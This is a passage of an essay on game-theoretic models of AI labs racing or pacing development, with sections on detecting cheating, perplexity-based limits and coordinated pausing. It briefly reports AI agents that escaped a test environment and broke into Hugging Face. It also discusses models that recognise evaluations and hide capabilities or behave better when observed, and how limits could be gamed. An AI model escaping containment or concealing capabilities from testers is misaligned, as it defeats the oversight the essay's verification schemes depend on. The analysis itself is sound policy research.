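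A hazard above 0.06 makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. If a firm's own progress adds 0.25 a year to its profit and its rival's takes away 0.15, racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Between 0.06 and 0.15, both firms would be better off pacing but can get stuck racing, as in the two-firm game. Nor can one firm solve this by slowing down first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical cases from this range, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival draws level and then races again. It earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, against 0.3448 if it races from the start. The loss of only about 1.5 per cent is enough to make the firm race.

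The model also provides a partial answer to the worry that punishing a defector would bring back the danger, since the only punishment is a return to racing. In the middle region, the threat to return to racing is as credible as in the two-firm game. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the firms can sustain permanent pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach, if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to each of them as racing. Above the upper cutoff, the threat is not credible, but the firms don't need it because pacing is an equilibrium without it.

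Where the firms start matters as much as how dangerous racing is. In the illustration with a hazard of 0.10, which is high enough for pacing, two evenly matched firms already above the safety threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 2.6 years. If it would take longer, they keep racing, because pausing would mean forgoing growth while their existing models remained dangerous. This matters for the 2026 proposals, whose supporters believe that capabilities are already ahead of safety. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, which would fall within the limit in this example, but the limit depends on every number assumed.

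The pacing strategy also requires a leader to let its rival catch up, and so give up the commercial advantage that Amodei thought coordination would preserve. An agreement that kept the firms in their current order would differ from the one in the theorem, and a follower would have less reason to accept it.

Faster safety research makes agreement easier, because a firm that keeps to the threshold then gives up less growth. If safety advanced at 0.8 of full speed instead of 0.4, the two cutoffs in the illustration would fall from 0.06 to 0.02 and from 0.15 to 0.05. Greater patience also makes agreement easier when the hazard rises with distance, because the greatest danger comes late in a race.

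### How a prize drives firms to race

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind still earns profits and can still catch up. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes instead that firms compete for a single commercial prize. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when an AI model can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three laboratories chooses once what share of its computing power to put into capability research. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

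More capable models are more dangerous, and so are rapid jumps in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers at every later stage. A laboratory that slows down is therefore better prepared when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out what all of them stood to gain.

Two forces make the laboratories go faster than they would if they chose their pace together. The first is the contest for the prize, because a laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win. In Gan's baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. A laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other therefore wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if none had a lead. If all three arrived a year sooner, their chances would not change, so as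 a group they gain nothing from the contest.

Gan calls the second force the *hazard externality*. Each laboratory keeps the whole benefit of arriving early but counts only its own third of the danger it adds for all three.

Gan measures the two forces by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a laboratory accepts it. Let *N* be the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the strength of the advantage from a head start, and π the prize's share of what the industry is worth at the end. Laboratories bound by a common rule accept the month if it cuts the hazard by at least *r*, which is 0.25 per cent. A racing laboratory demands

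*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π = 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 per cent,

or 33 times as much. Of that, 0.25 points come from ordinary discounting, 0.5 from the hazard externality and 7.5 from the contest.

| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, with no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
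| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research. The takeoff still finishes in under six years because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which gives each laboratory almost 3,000 times as much after 69 months. The year's delay in the last row is closer to what the companies have discussed. It removes 28 of the 75 percentage points of risk, a considerable reduction but much smaller than the full rule's. Spending more on safety is also no substitute for slowing down. If every laboratory raised its safety share to 25 per cent, racing would still carry a 53.6 per cent risk, against 4.1 per cent under a common rule with the same safety share, because the laboratories would use part of the added safety to race harder.

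Gan's abstract attributes over 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule to the contest, but this share depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. If each laboratory first counts all the hazard it adds, removing the contest then closes 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, and a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will take far greater risks for the same prize. Neither the contest nor the uncounted hazard alone would make the laboratories devote even 4 per cent of their computing power to capability research.

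The figures for racing are inputs to the model, not results. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and rest on its judgment. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to do so. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of that choice discounting and the hazard externality cannot explain. The model can show how strongly the prize would have to attract AI developers to produce such a race, but not that it actually attracts them that strongly.

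Gan also recalculates everything for a less dangerous race, with a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe. The common rule lowers that risk to 3.8 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 69 points to 21. For a racing laboratory to accept a month of delay, the month must achieve 6.9 times as much as the common rule requires, down from 33 times. Removing the contest closes 69 per cent of the gap if it is done first, but 44 per cent on average over both orders, so the hazard externality now matters more than the prize.

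Outside estimates do not settle which case is closer to the truth. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also puts the risk at 75 per cent for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers find medians of 5 to 10 per cent. These estimates are for different events and periods, so they are not strictly comparable. But if the risk of a full-speed race is below about 11.8 per cent, the laboratories in Gan's model would not choose the assumed pace however strong the contest, so the model cannot be calibrated.

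Both forces would disappear, without any limit on speed, if every laboratory published its findings about capabilities as soon as it made them. All three would then work from one shared frontier, so none could get ahead, and each would move the same frontier that endangers it. Gan shows that they would voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. This benchmark assumes full and instant publication, but real releases come late, laboratories keep some research to themselves, and published findings also reach foreign rivals. A private agreement to publish everything would also give each party a reason to hold back its best result, which is another form of the original temptation.

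### What a firm can do when its rival speeds up

A voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would fail in Gan's model, but Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep one under suitable conditions. Much of the disagreement comes from timing. Gan's laboratories choose a research share once and never revise it, so a laboratory that breaks the pledge faces no response. This is a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which restraint fails almost by construction. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other continuously and can change speed at any moment. Gan acknowledges that letting laboratories respond to rivals could change the results.

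The reward for speed also differs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lead raises profits smoothly, while in Gan's it improves the odds of winning a prize that only one laboratory can win. Gan's model therefore gives an idea of how strong the temptation might be, while Fudenberg and Koh's shows when a prompt response could restrain it.

The older literature is divided in the same way. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that happens once. Each team has some ability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus precaution builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with a probability equal to its level of precaution, and otherwise causes a disaster. "Enmity" measures how badly a team takes a rival's success, from 0 (indifference) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

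Suppose two teams know neither their own ability nor each other's, and abilities vary as widely as precautions can. If the teams have full enmity, each takes half of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If they have half as much enmity, both take full precautions and the chance falls to zero. A company's enmity depends largely on what it would lose if a rival won, so a smaller or more widely shared prize would have the same effect.

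Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's abilities. For two teams with full enmity, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, information makes restraint possible. The results are compatible because a team that plays once can use information only to judge how much risk it needs to take, whereas a firm that can respond to a rival can also use information to punish it.

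Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add promises and punishments explicitly. In their race, unsafe development is faster and cheaper than safe development, but a team that wins by taking risks may lose everything in a disaster. Let *s* be the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development, and *p* the chance that a disaster strikes a winner that took risks throughout. When *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*, unsafe development is better for the group as well as for each team. When *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), teams choose safety on their own. When *p* is between these values, the teams face a dilemma: the group would do better with safety, but the teams drift into taking risks. If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, the dilemma arises when *p* is between 33 and 78 per cent.

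Before each race, two teams can promise each other to develop safely. The promise binds them only if both make it. A team that keeps the promise can then punish a partner that breaks it by slowing the partner's development, though this also slows its own somewhat. In a simulated population of 100 teams that tended to copy the more successful ones, this arrangement reduced unsafe development in the dilemma zone. Unlike punishing all unsafe development, it also left teams free to take risks when doing so was better for everyone.

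The successful teams promised safety, delivered it if the other side promised too, and took risks otherwise. This is close to Anthropic's conditional pledge of June. But the outcome depended on punishment that slowed the violator a lot and the punisher only a little. When punishment slowed both equally, some teams that signed and then cheated survived. Han and colleagues suggest penalizing violators by damaging their reputation and using legal contracts to secure compliance. Rival developers can hardly count on such contracts, and a bad reputation may not slow anyone down. The result therefore supports voluntary commitments among firms that can already slow a violator, but it does not show that AI developers can.

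### When one firm can win for good

In the two-firm game, even odds that the contest is about to end for good are enough to make a firm cheat. The exact limit depends on how patient the firms are. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a chance *q* in each period that the contest ends for good, a firm gives the next period a weight of 0.95(1 − *q*). It keeps the agreement if this reaches the 0.5 that the game requires, that is, if

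0.95(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.5, or *q* ≤ 1 − 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.47.

A firm cheats if the chance that the contest ends after each period is higher than about 0.47. That threshold seems lenient, since a contest with that chance of ending lasts only about two periods on average. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies how language models behave as competing AI companies, using a race game that ends with probability 0.2 after every round from the fifth on. Firms in the two-firm game with that chance of ending would still give the next period a weight of 0.76 and would keep their agreement.

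But this calculation includes only the lost chance to punish, not the prize for winning. Suppose the firm that is ahead when the contest ends receives 60, as much as six periods of mutual restraint. Firms that behave alike have equal chances of winning, and a firm that races while its rival holds back wins three times out of four. Restraint then fails once *q* passes about 0.32. A decisive win therefore weakens an agreement in two ways, by removing the punishment for cheating and by rewarding the firm that was cheating.

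Shared danger, unlike the prize, makes restraint easier to sustain. Suppose the contest has even odds of ending in each period, so that restraint fails if racing is harmless. If racing by either firm instead risks a disaster that wipes out all later profits, including the prize, restraint can hold again. The chance of disaster must be about 9 per cent per period without the prize of 60, and about 13 per cent with it. The prize raises the requirement only moderately because a firm that keeps the agreement also has a chance of winning it, which a disaster would destroy. These percentages depend on invented profits and are not estimates of the actual risk, but they show that restraint can still hold in a winner-take-all contest if both firms believe the danger is substantial.

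The size of the market matters for the same reason. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. So as investors' expectations of AI grow, it may take more shared danger to make firms hold back.

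An agreement also affects how soon the contest ends. If all the firms slow down, a decisive breakthrough in any given year becomes less likely, so each firm has more future benefits to lose by cheating. But firms that expect the agreement to collapse have reason to think the contest will end soon, and so to cheat before the others do. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain if it begins well before any firm is close to a decisive lead. If Amodei is right that AI already speeds up its own development, the time before that point may be short.

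### Whether real firms resemble the ones in the models

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms estimate the hazard correctly. Real developers disagree about it, and that disagreement can break an agreement. A hazard of 0.06 a year, the lower cutoff in the illustration, adds up to a 45 per cent chance of disaster over ten years. A company that expects a 10 per cent chance over the same decade sees a hazard of about 0.01 a year. It would prefer that everyone race, so the threat of a race does not deter it from breaking the agreement. The agreement therefore holds only if even its least worried member fears a race enough to be deterred. Zuckerberg's refusal to back a slowdown suggests that Meta might be that least worried member.

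Firms that agree about the danger can still fail to trust each other. In their earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm suspects its rival of being a type that never stops. The danger is high enough that two rational firms would both rather stop immediately, but news that a firm has stopped arrives late. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. Two rational firms become very unlikely to race forever only when trust is high. Leaders may build trust by saying publicly that they would stop if others did, although a firm that meant to keep racing could say the same.

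The models also count only the firms' own losses. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a disaster matters to a firm only because it ends the firm's profits. A disaster that harmed millions of people would cost society far more than the companies' value, so at some levels of danger the public would want a slowdown and the firms would not. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they took account of any social losses. The executives and staff who signed the July letter presumably care about more than profit, and an extinction-level disaster would kill them too. A model of profit-maximising firms cannot show how far such concern would survive pressure from investors.

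Lesser disasters pose a harder problem, because they might not hurt the firms equally. In Han and colleagues' race, the loss falls on the team that took the risk. If a rival's accident would only remove a competitor, a careful firm has less reason to restrain that rival, though the rival has more reason to restrain itself. Firms fully share the danger only if an accident at one would shut down the whole industry, either through physical destruction or because governments closed every laboratory in response. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to pause some of its own work but left its competitors free to carry on.

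Finally, results for two firms may not hold for five or six. Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper bound on racing in *Racing to Ruin*. In their proof, each firm stops at a certain point because it knows that its rival will see this and stop too. They remark that the argument extends to any number of firms. The first to stop knows that the others will notice, the second knows the same about those that remain, and so on until the last firm is alone and prefers to stop. But this requires every firm to see all the others, to be rational, and to know that the others are rational. Having more competitors may also make the race riskier. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts them from safety towards speed, and in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams raises the chance of disaster.

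## Whether each firm can tell if the others are keeping the agreement

A threat to start racing again deters cheating only if the other firms notice it in time. In the two-firm game they notice after one period, and in the main version of Fudenberg and Koh's model they notice at once. AI developers could take much longer to notice, because a company can train a model for months and use it internally for months more before anyone outside sees it.

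### What slow detection costs

Suppose that cheating goes unseen for *k* periods. The firm that cheats earns 16 in each of them and 4 in every later period, for a total of

16(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + 4δᵏ/(1 − δ).

A firm that keeps the agreement still earns 10/(1 − δ). Keeping it pays at least as well when 10 ≥ 16 − 12δᵏ, or

δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

If the rival notices a breach after one period, δ must be at least 0.5, as before. If the rival takes four periods to notice, δ must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, which is about 0.84.

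Slow detection undermines an agreement mainly when the contest might end before anyone discovers the cheating. With a discount factor of 0.95 and detection after one period, a firm keeps the agreement as long as the chance that the contest ends in each period is no more than 0.47. If detection takes four periods, that chance can be no more than about 0.11. Ordinary impatience alone seldom makes slow detection a problem. A firm that discounts money at 10 per cent a year would gain from cheating only if it could hide it for more than seven years.

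Detection may also depend on luck. If the other firms catch a cheat with probability *d* in each period, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + *d*), so a one-in-four chance of detection requires a discount factor of 0.8. False alarms do more harm. If firms also wrongly conclude, with probability *f* in each period, that an honest rival has cheated, and then race forever, the condition is

δ ≥ 1/(1 + *d* − 2*f*).

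If firms have an even chance of catching a cheat, the agreement holds only if δ is at least 0.67 without false alarms, or 0.77 if one period in ten brings a false alarm. False alarms weaken the link between cheating and punishment, and they also shorten the life of the agreement, so a firm has less to lose by cheating. Yet firms cannot ignore doubtful evidence. Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in "Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information" (1984) that cartels that cannot observe cheating directly have to start occasional price wars even when nobody has cheated, because cheating would be profitable if they let every bad sign pass.

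Fudenberg and Koh study a delay of a kind that AI developers actually face. In this version of their model, a new capability earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed lag *L*, when the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly switches from the safe speed *g* to full speed builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can react. The rival can never close this gap, because it cannot go faster than full speed. With a constant hazard rate, the result depends on the same two cutoffs as before:

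- Below the lower cutoff, firms cannot sustain pacing however short the lag.
- Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it only if the lag is no longer than a critical value, *L\**.
- From the upper cutoff upwards, they can sustain it whatever the lag.

Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

The critical lag is very sensitive to the hazard. With the same illustrative rates as before, the cutoffs are 0.06 and 0.15. The firms can tolerate a lag of about six months at a hazard of 0.065 a year, a year at 0.07, and about four and a half years at 0.10. Tech Trenches cites Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. A four-month lag would undo an agreement in this illustration only if the hazard barely exceeded the lower cutoff. But the rates are invented, and if profits, hazard and discounting all moved ten times as fast, each critical lag would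 shrink to a tenth, so the one-year lag would become about five weeks.

The model probably understates the problem, because it treats an undeployed AI system as harmless. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, so an AI system can endanger other companies before its developer sells it to anyone. A hidden system can also speed up research on the next one.

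### What an agreement could limit

How long cheating stays hidden depends on what the firms agree to limit. There are five main candidates.

| Limit on | What an outsider can observe | How a firm could evade the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Data centres, their power supply and large chip orders, but not what the chips are computing | Describe training as customer service or research, or get more out of each calculation |
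| Kinds of training run | Almost nothing until a model comes out | Move the work to a kind of training that the agreement does not name |
| AI used to build AI | Almost nothing | Label research on capabilities as safety work |
| Measured capability | The performance of released models | Make a model do badly on the chosen test, or leave the strongest model untested |
| Release dates | Everything | Keep using the model internally |

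Limits on release dates are the easiest to check but restrain firms the least. A firm that delays a launch loses sales but can still use the unreleased model to build its successor. A limit on using AI to build AI would address the acceleration that worries Amodei most, but outsiders can see almost none of that work. For example, Anthropic's own 14-day wait exempts alignment, security and safety work, and Tech Trenches points out that the company itself decides what counts as exempt work and what counts as capabilities research.

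Compute is an intermediate case because chips and power stations are hard to hide, and suppliers know who buys them, but a limit on compute doesn't account for improvements in efficiency. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, and many with far fewer. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models above that threshold. A cap at the same level would not have restricted most of Anthropic's releases that year.

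A limit on capability accounts for gains in efficiency, but the AI policy writer Zach Stein-Perlman objects that it lets research continue (comment on Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Laboratories would keep discovering better methods, he argues, and could jump ahead as soon as the limit ended. He prefers caps on compute, followed by compulsory delays before deployment.

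### Observers inside the companies

An evaluator embedded in a company, with continuing access like an employee's, could check all five limits much sooner than a rival could. Fudenberg and Koh give METR, the independent evaluator, as an example. They note that such an evaluator shortens or removes the lag in their model by revealing internal progress before deployment. Firms can therefore gain by committing to this kind of monitoring.

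Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit evaluators, and Amodei reported in November that Anthropic's evaluators had started work. Mowshowitz writes that the commitment has "not entirely survived contact with reality". He credits the laboratories with letting evaluators in, but says they have not granted fully employee-like access because it is expensive and inconvenient and because they have intellectual property to protect. This is a commentator's judgment and not an audit, but any company would face the obstacles he describes. The auditors that companies promised under the White House Accord have a different task, since the accord concerns internal controls.

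An evaluator who discovers a breach also has to be able to tell the company's rivals. Amodei proposed the evaluators to check a company's safety practices, but a company could follow its own safety rules and still exceed a limit it had agreed with its rivals, so the evaluators would have to check that limit too. Published reports are a poor substitute for informing rivals directly if the company can first remove commercially sensitive passages, because rivals would need those passages to judge how far the company has got. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected, though he had no inside information, that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic contained the company's perplexity scores. If he was right, an outside evaluator already had the figures that OpenAI wanted laboratories to share, while Anthropic's rivals had not seen them.

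The evaluator could get round this by telling the other parties only whether a firm had crossed the agreed line. Trade secrets would stay inside the company, and the firms would have less reason to fear antitrust law than if they read each other's files. The others would then have to trust an evaluator who depends on the firm for access and perhaps for pay, which is Karpf's objection. But the evaluator would not have to see everything. In the two-firm game, a 50% chance of catching a breach in each period is enough to keep any firm with a discount factor of at least 0.67 in the agreement, provided there are no false alarms.

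### Pachocki's common limits

Evaluators need a line to check, and the log-perplexity limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed on 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), would provide one. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position *i* in a text of *N* tokens, its log-perplexity is

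−(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ).

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69. Researchers also call this measure cross-entropy loss, or pretraining loss when they apply it to a model that has just finished pretraining.

OpenAI published its scores on a fixed set of data that it had kept out of training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes the abilities that the company saw appear as the score fell. The table adds the average probability (geometric mean) that each score implies for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

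| | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki says that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more abilities to appear when models reach scores of 0.68 to 0.70, and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He suggests that developers might need a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, before they pass the first limit. Rosario (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that Pachocki did not say what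 the first limit should be or when it should start.

Models could reach that range soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's scores and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI says its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The new rate is estimated from few models, and OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden change is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

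### Whether the scores can be compared

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models each have a total loss of 1,000 on the same 4,000-byte text, they predict it equally well. But if one company's system splits the text into 1,250 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,600, the first model scores 1,000/1,250 = 0.80 and the second scores 1,000/1,600 = 0.625. A limit of 0.70 for both companies would then stop the second but not the first. Davidmanheim raised this objection on the day of Pachocki's post, pointing out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so it would seem closer to any limit.

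Dividing by bytes solves the problem, since both models then have a loss of 1,000/4,000 = 0.25 per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, suggested a measure of this kind. Three OpenAI employees answered Davidmanheim's point by saying that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The arithmetic is easy, but a formal agreement would need to include the adjustment from the start. Otherwise, a firm could raise its loss per token, and so move away from the limit, by switching to longer tokens.

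The test data cause more trouble. A model's loss depends on how predictable the text is, and OpenAI drew its dataset from its own computer code. Microsoft could compare its model directly because it had access to that dataset and uses the same tokens. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, but used its own data and units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that outsiders can therefore compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. A trusted third party could run every company's model on one secret dataset, but the firms would still have to agree on what belonged in it, knowing that a dataset full of code would bring a company that specialises in code closer to the limit.

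### What the score misses

When the companies exchanged curves, they disagreed about what to base a limit on. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thanked OpenAI for its figures but argued that using loss has three drawbacks.

The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, and o3 has 0.902. IT之家 reports that on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the three models score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A ceiling of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The capability scores are Anthropic's own, but OpenAI's Pachocki also wrote,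 in a passage that Mint's *Explained* reproduces, that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity.

Even for the raw model, a better score does not always mean more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the measure rewards confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose one model always prefers the correct answer of two but gives it a probability of only 51 per cent, so its loss is 0.67. Another gives its preferred answer 99 per cent and is right nine times out of ten, so its loss is 0.47. The second model gets the better score because its loss is lower, although it makes more mistakes.

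The second drawback is that developers can manipulate the score. Companies normally want their models to do well on tests, but under a ceiling they would want this score to look bad. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks that changes in training could worsen the loss while barely reducing the model's real ability. As a crude example, a developer could make a model put half of its probability on a token that never occurs. This would add ln 2, or 0.69, to its log-perplexity, raising it from 0.70 to 1.39. Software that blocked the useless token would then restore the original model exactly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would do badly on ordinary text. An embedded evaluator who could run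 the model and examine its training would probably catch tricks like these, but a rival who received only the final number would not.

Kaplan's third concern is that a ceiling on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this training and says that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Its larger models also scored lower for misalignment in its automated tests, with 2.67 for the large Fable 5.2 and 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5. Kaplan cautions that the larger models may be better at recognising a test, so their lower scores may partly reflect better behaviour under observation.

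These objections rule out a limit based on log-perplexity alone, but Pachocki wrote of "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would add tests of finished models, tests of how well a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up AI research, embedded auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other pacing proposals, and could form part of a better scheme. Davidmanheim thinks the raw model's perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives. So the two companies' scientists are close to agreeing on what to measure, but they are much further from agreeing on who should do it.

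Their exchange is still the best sign so far that rivals will show each other their progress. Within two weeks of OpenAI's publication, Microsoft and Anthropic both responded with their own figures. OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves include internal models, information that stays hidden in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Mowshowitz had expected securities law to keep Anthropic silent until at least 14 December, after its stock market listing. But each company chose what to publish and measured it itself, and none was yet under a limit that gave it a reason to cheat.

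### Pausing when a model fails a test

An agreement could also leave firms free to advance until one of them finds something dangerous. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed this in "Coordinated Pausing" (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
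3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Developers study the dangerous capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Under the third step, a firm that stops because of a bad result doesn't give its rivals time to overtake it, because they have to stop as well. But the scheme works only if the bad result becomes known, and the developer that finds it has the most to lose by reporting it. A developer can choose easy tests, run them late or keep quiet about a failure.

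Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when a model fails a test. In the first, pausing is voluntary and the only sanction is public pressure, which a developer can escape by concealing the failure. In the second, developers agree collectively to pause under specified conditions. They then have a duty to report failures, but each still relies on the others to be honest about their own tests. In the third, the developers hire one auditor to test all their models, and all agree to pause if any model fails. Concealment is harder than in the other two private versions because the auditor learns of a failure directly and can inform everyone at once. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett consider antitrust law a serious obstacle to the scheme.

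Even a single auditor can report only what the tests show. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are evaluating them, and a model that recognises a dangerous-capability test may hide what it can do. Log-perplexity is less exposed to this problem because it measures a raw model's predictions, before the model is trained to act as an assistant. The two proposals could therefore work together, with the auditor testing again when log-perplexity falls and the test results determining whether everyone pauses.

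## Whether shared suppliers and investors can hold an agreement together

An evaluator who discovers a breach can report it but cannot punish it. The other developers can punish it by racing again, but that brings back the danger the agreement was meant to reduce. A company that supplies chips to all the developers could instead cut off the one that broke the agreement, and an investor with shares in several of them would have its own reasons to want them all to be careful. The same few companies already supply, and partly own, most of the American frontier developers.

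### Who supplies and owns whom

Anthropic's links to suppliers and investors are the easiest to trace, because it had to describe them before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* quotes Anthropic's description of the large cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing capacity to Anthropic, sell Claude to their own customers for a fee, and offer models that compete with it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports the stakes Amazon and Google would hold after the listing. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) names seven technology companies that agreed to buy a further $26 billion of stock at the offer price.

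OpenAI is still private, so most of what is known about its links to investors and suppliers comes from announcements. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it held roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, and in February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of up to $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. xAI had also named Nvidia among its investors in January 2026, shortly before SpaceX bought xAI.

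SpaceX rents computing capacity to its rivals. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic would get all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, while xAI continued to use its successor, Colossus 2. By November, Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX were worth up to $120.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) reported in July that Google also rents from SpaceX, for about $920 million a month.

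Each date below is that of the announcement, filing or report.

| Company | What it supplies | Stakes in frontier developers | Its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips for most developers | OpenAI, $30bn (Feb 2026); xAI, undisclosed (Jan 2026); Anthropic, $10bn (Nov 2026) | Nemotron |
| TSMC | Manufacture of chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design | Anthropic, $0.5bn (Nov 2026) | None |
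| Microsoft | Cloud services: OpenAI, $250bn (Oct 2025); Anthropic, $44.9bn (Oct 2026) | OpenAI, about 27% (Oct 2025); Anthropic, $1bn (Nov 2026) | MAI |
| Amazon | Cloud services: OpenAI, $38bn (Nov 2025); Anthropic, $110bn (Oct 2026) | Anthropic, 14.7% (Nov 2026); OpenAI, up to $50bn (Feb 2026) | Nova |
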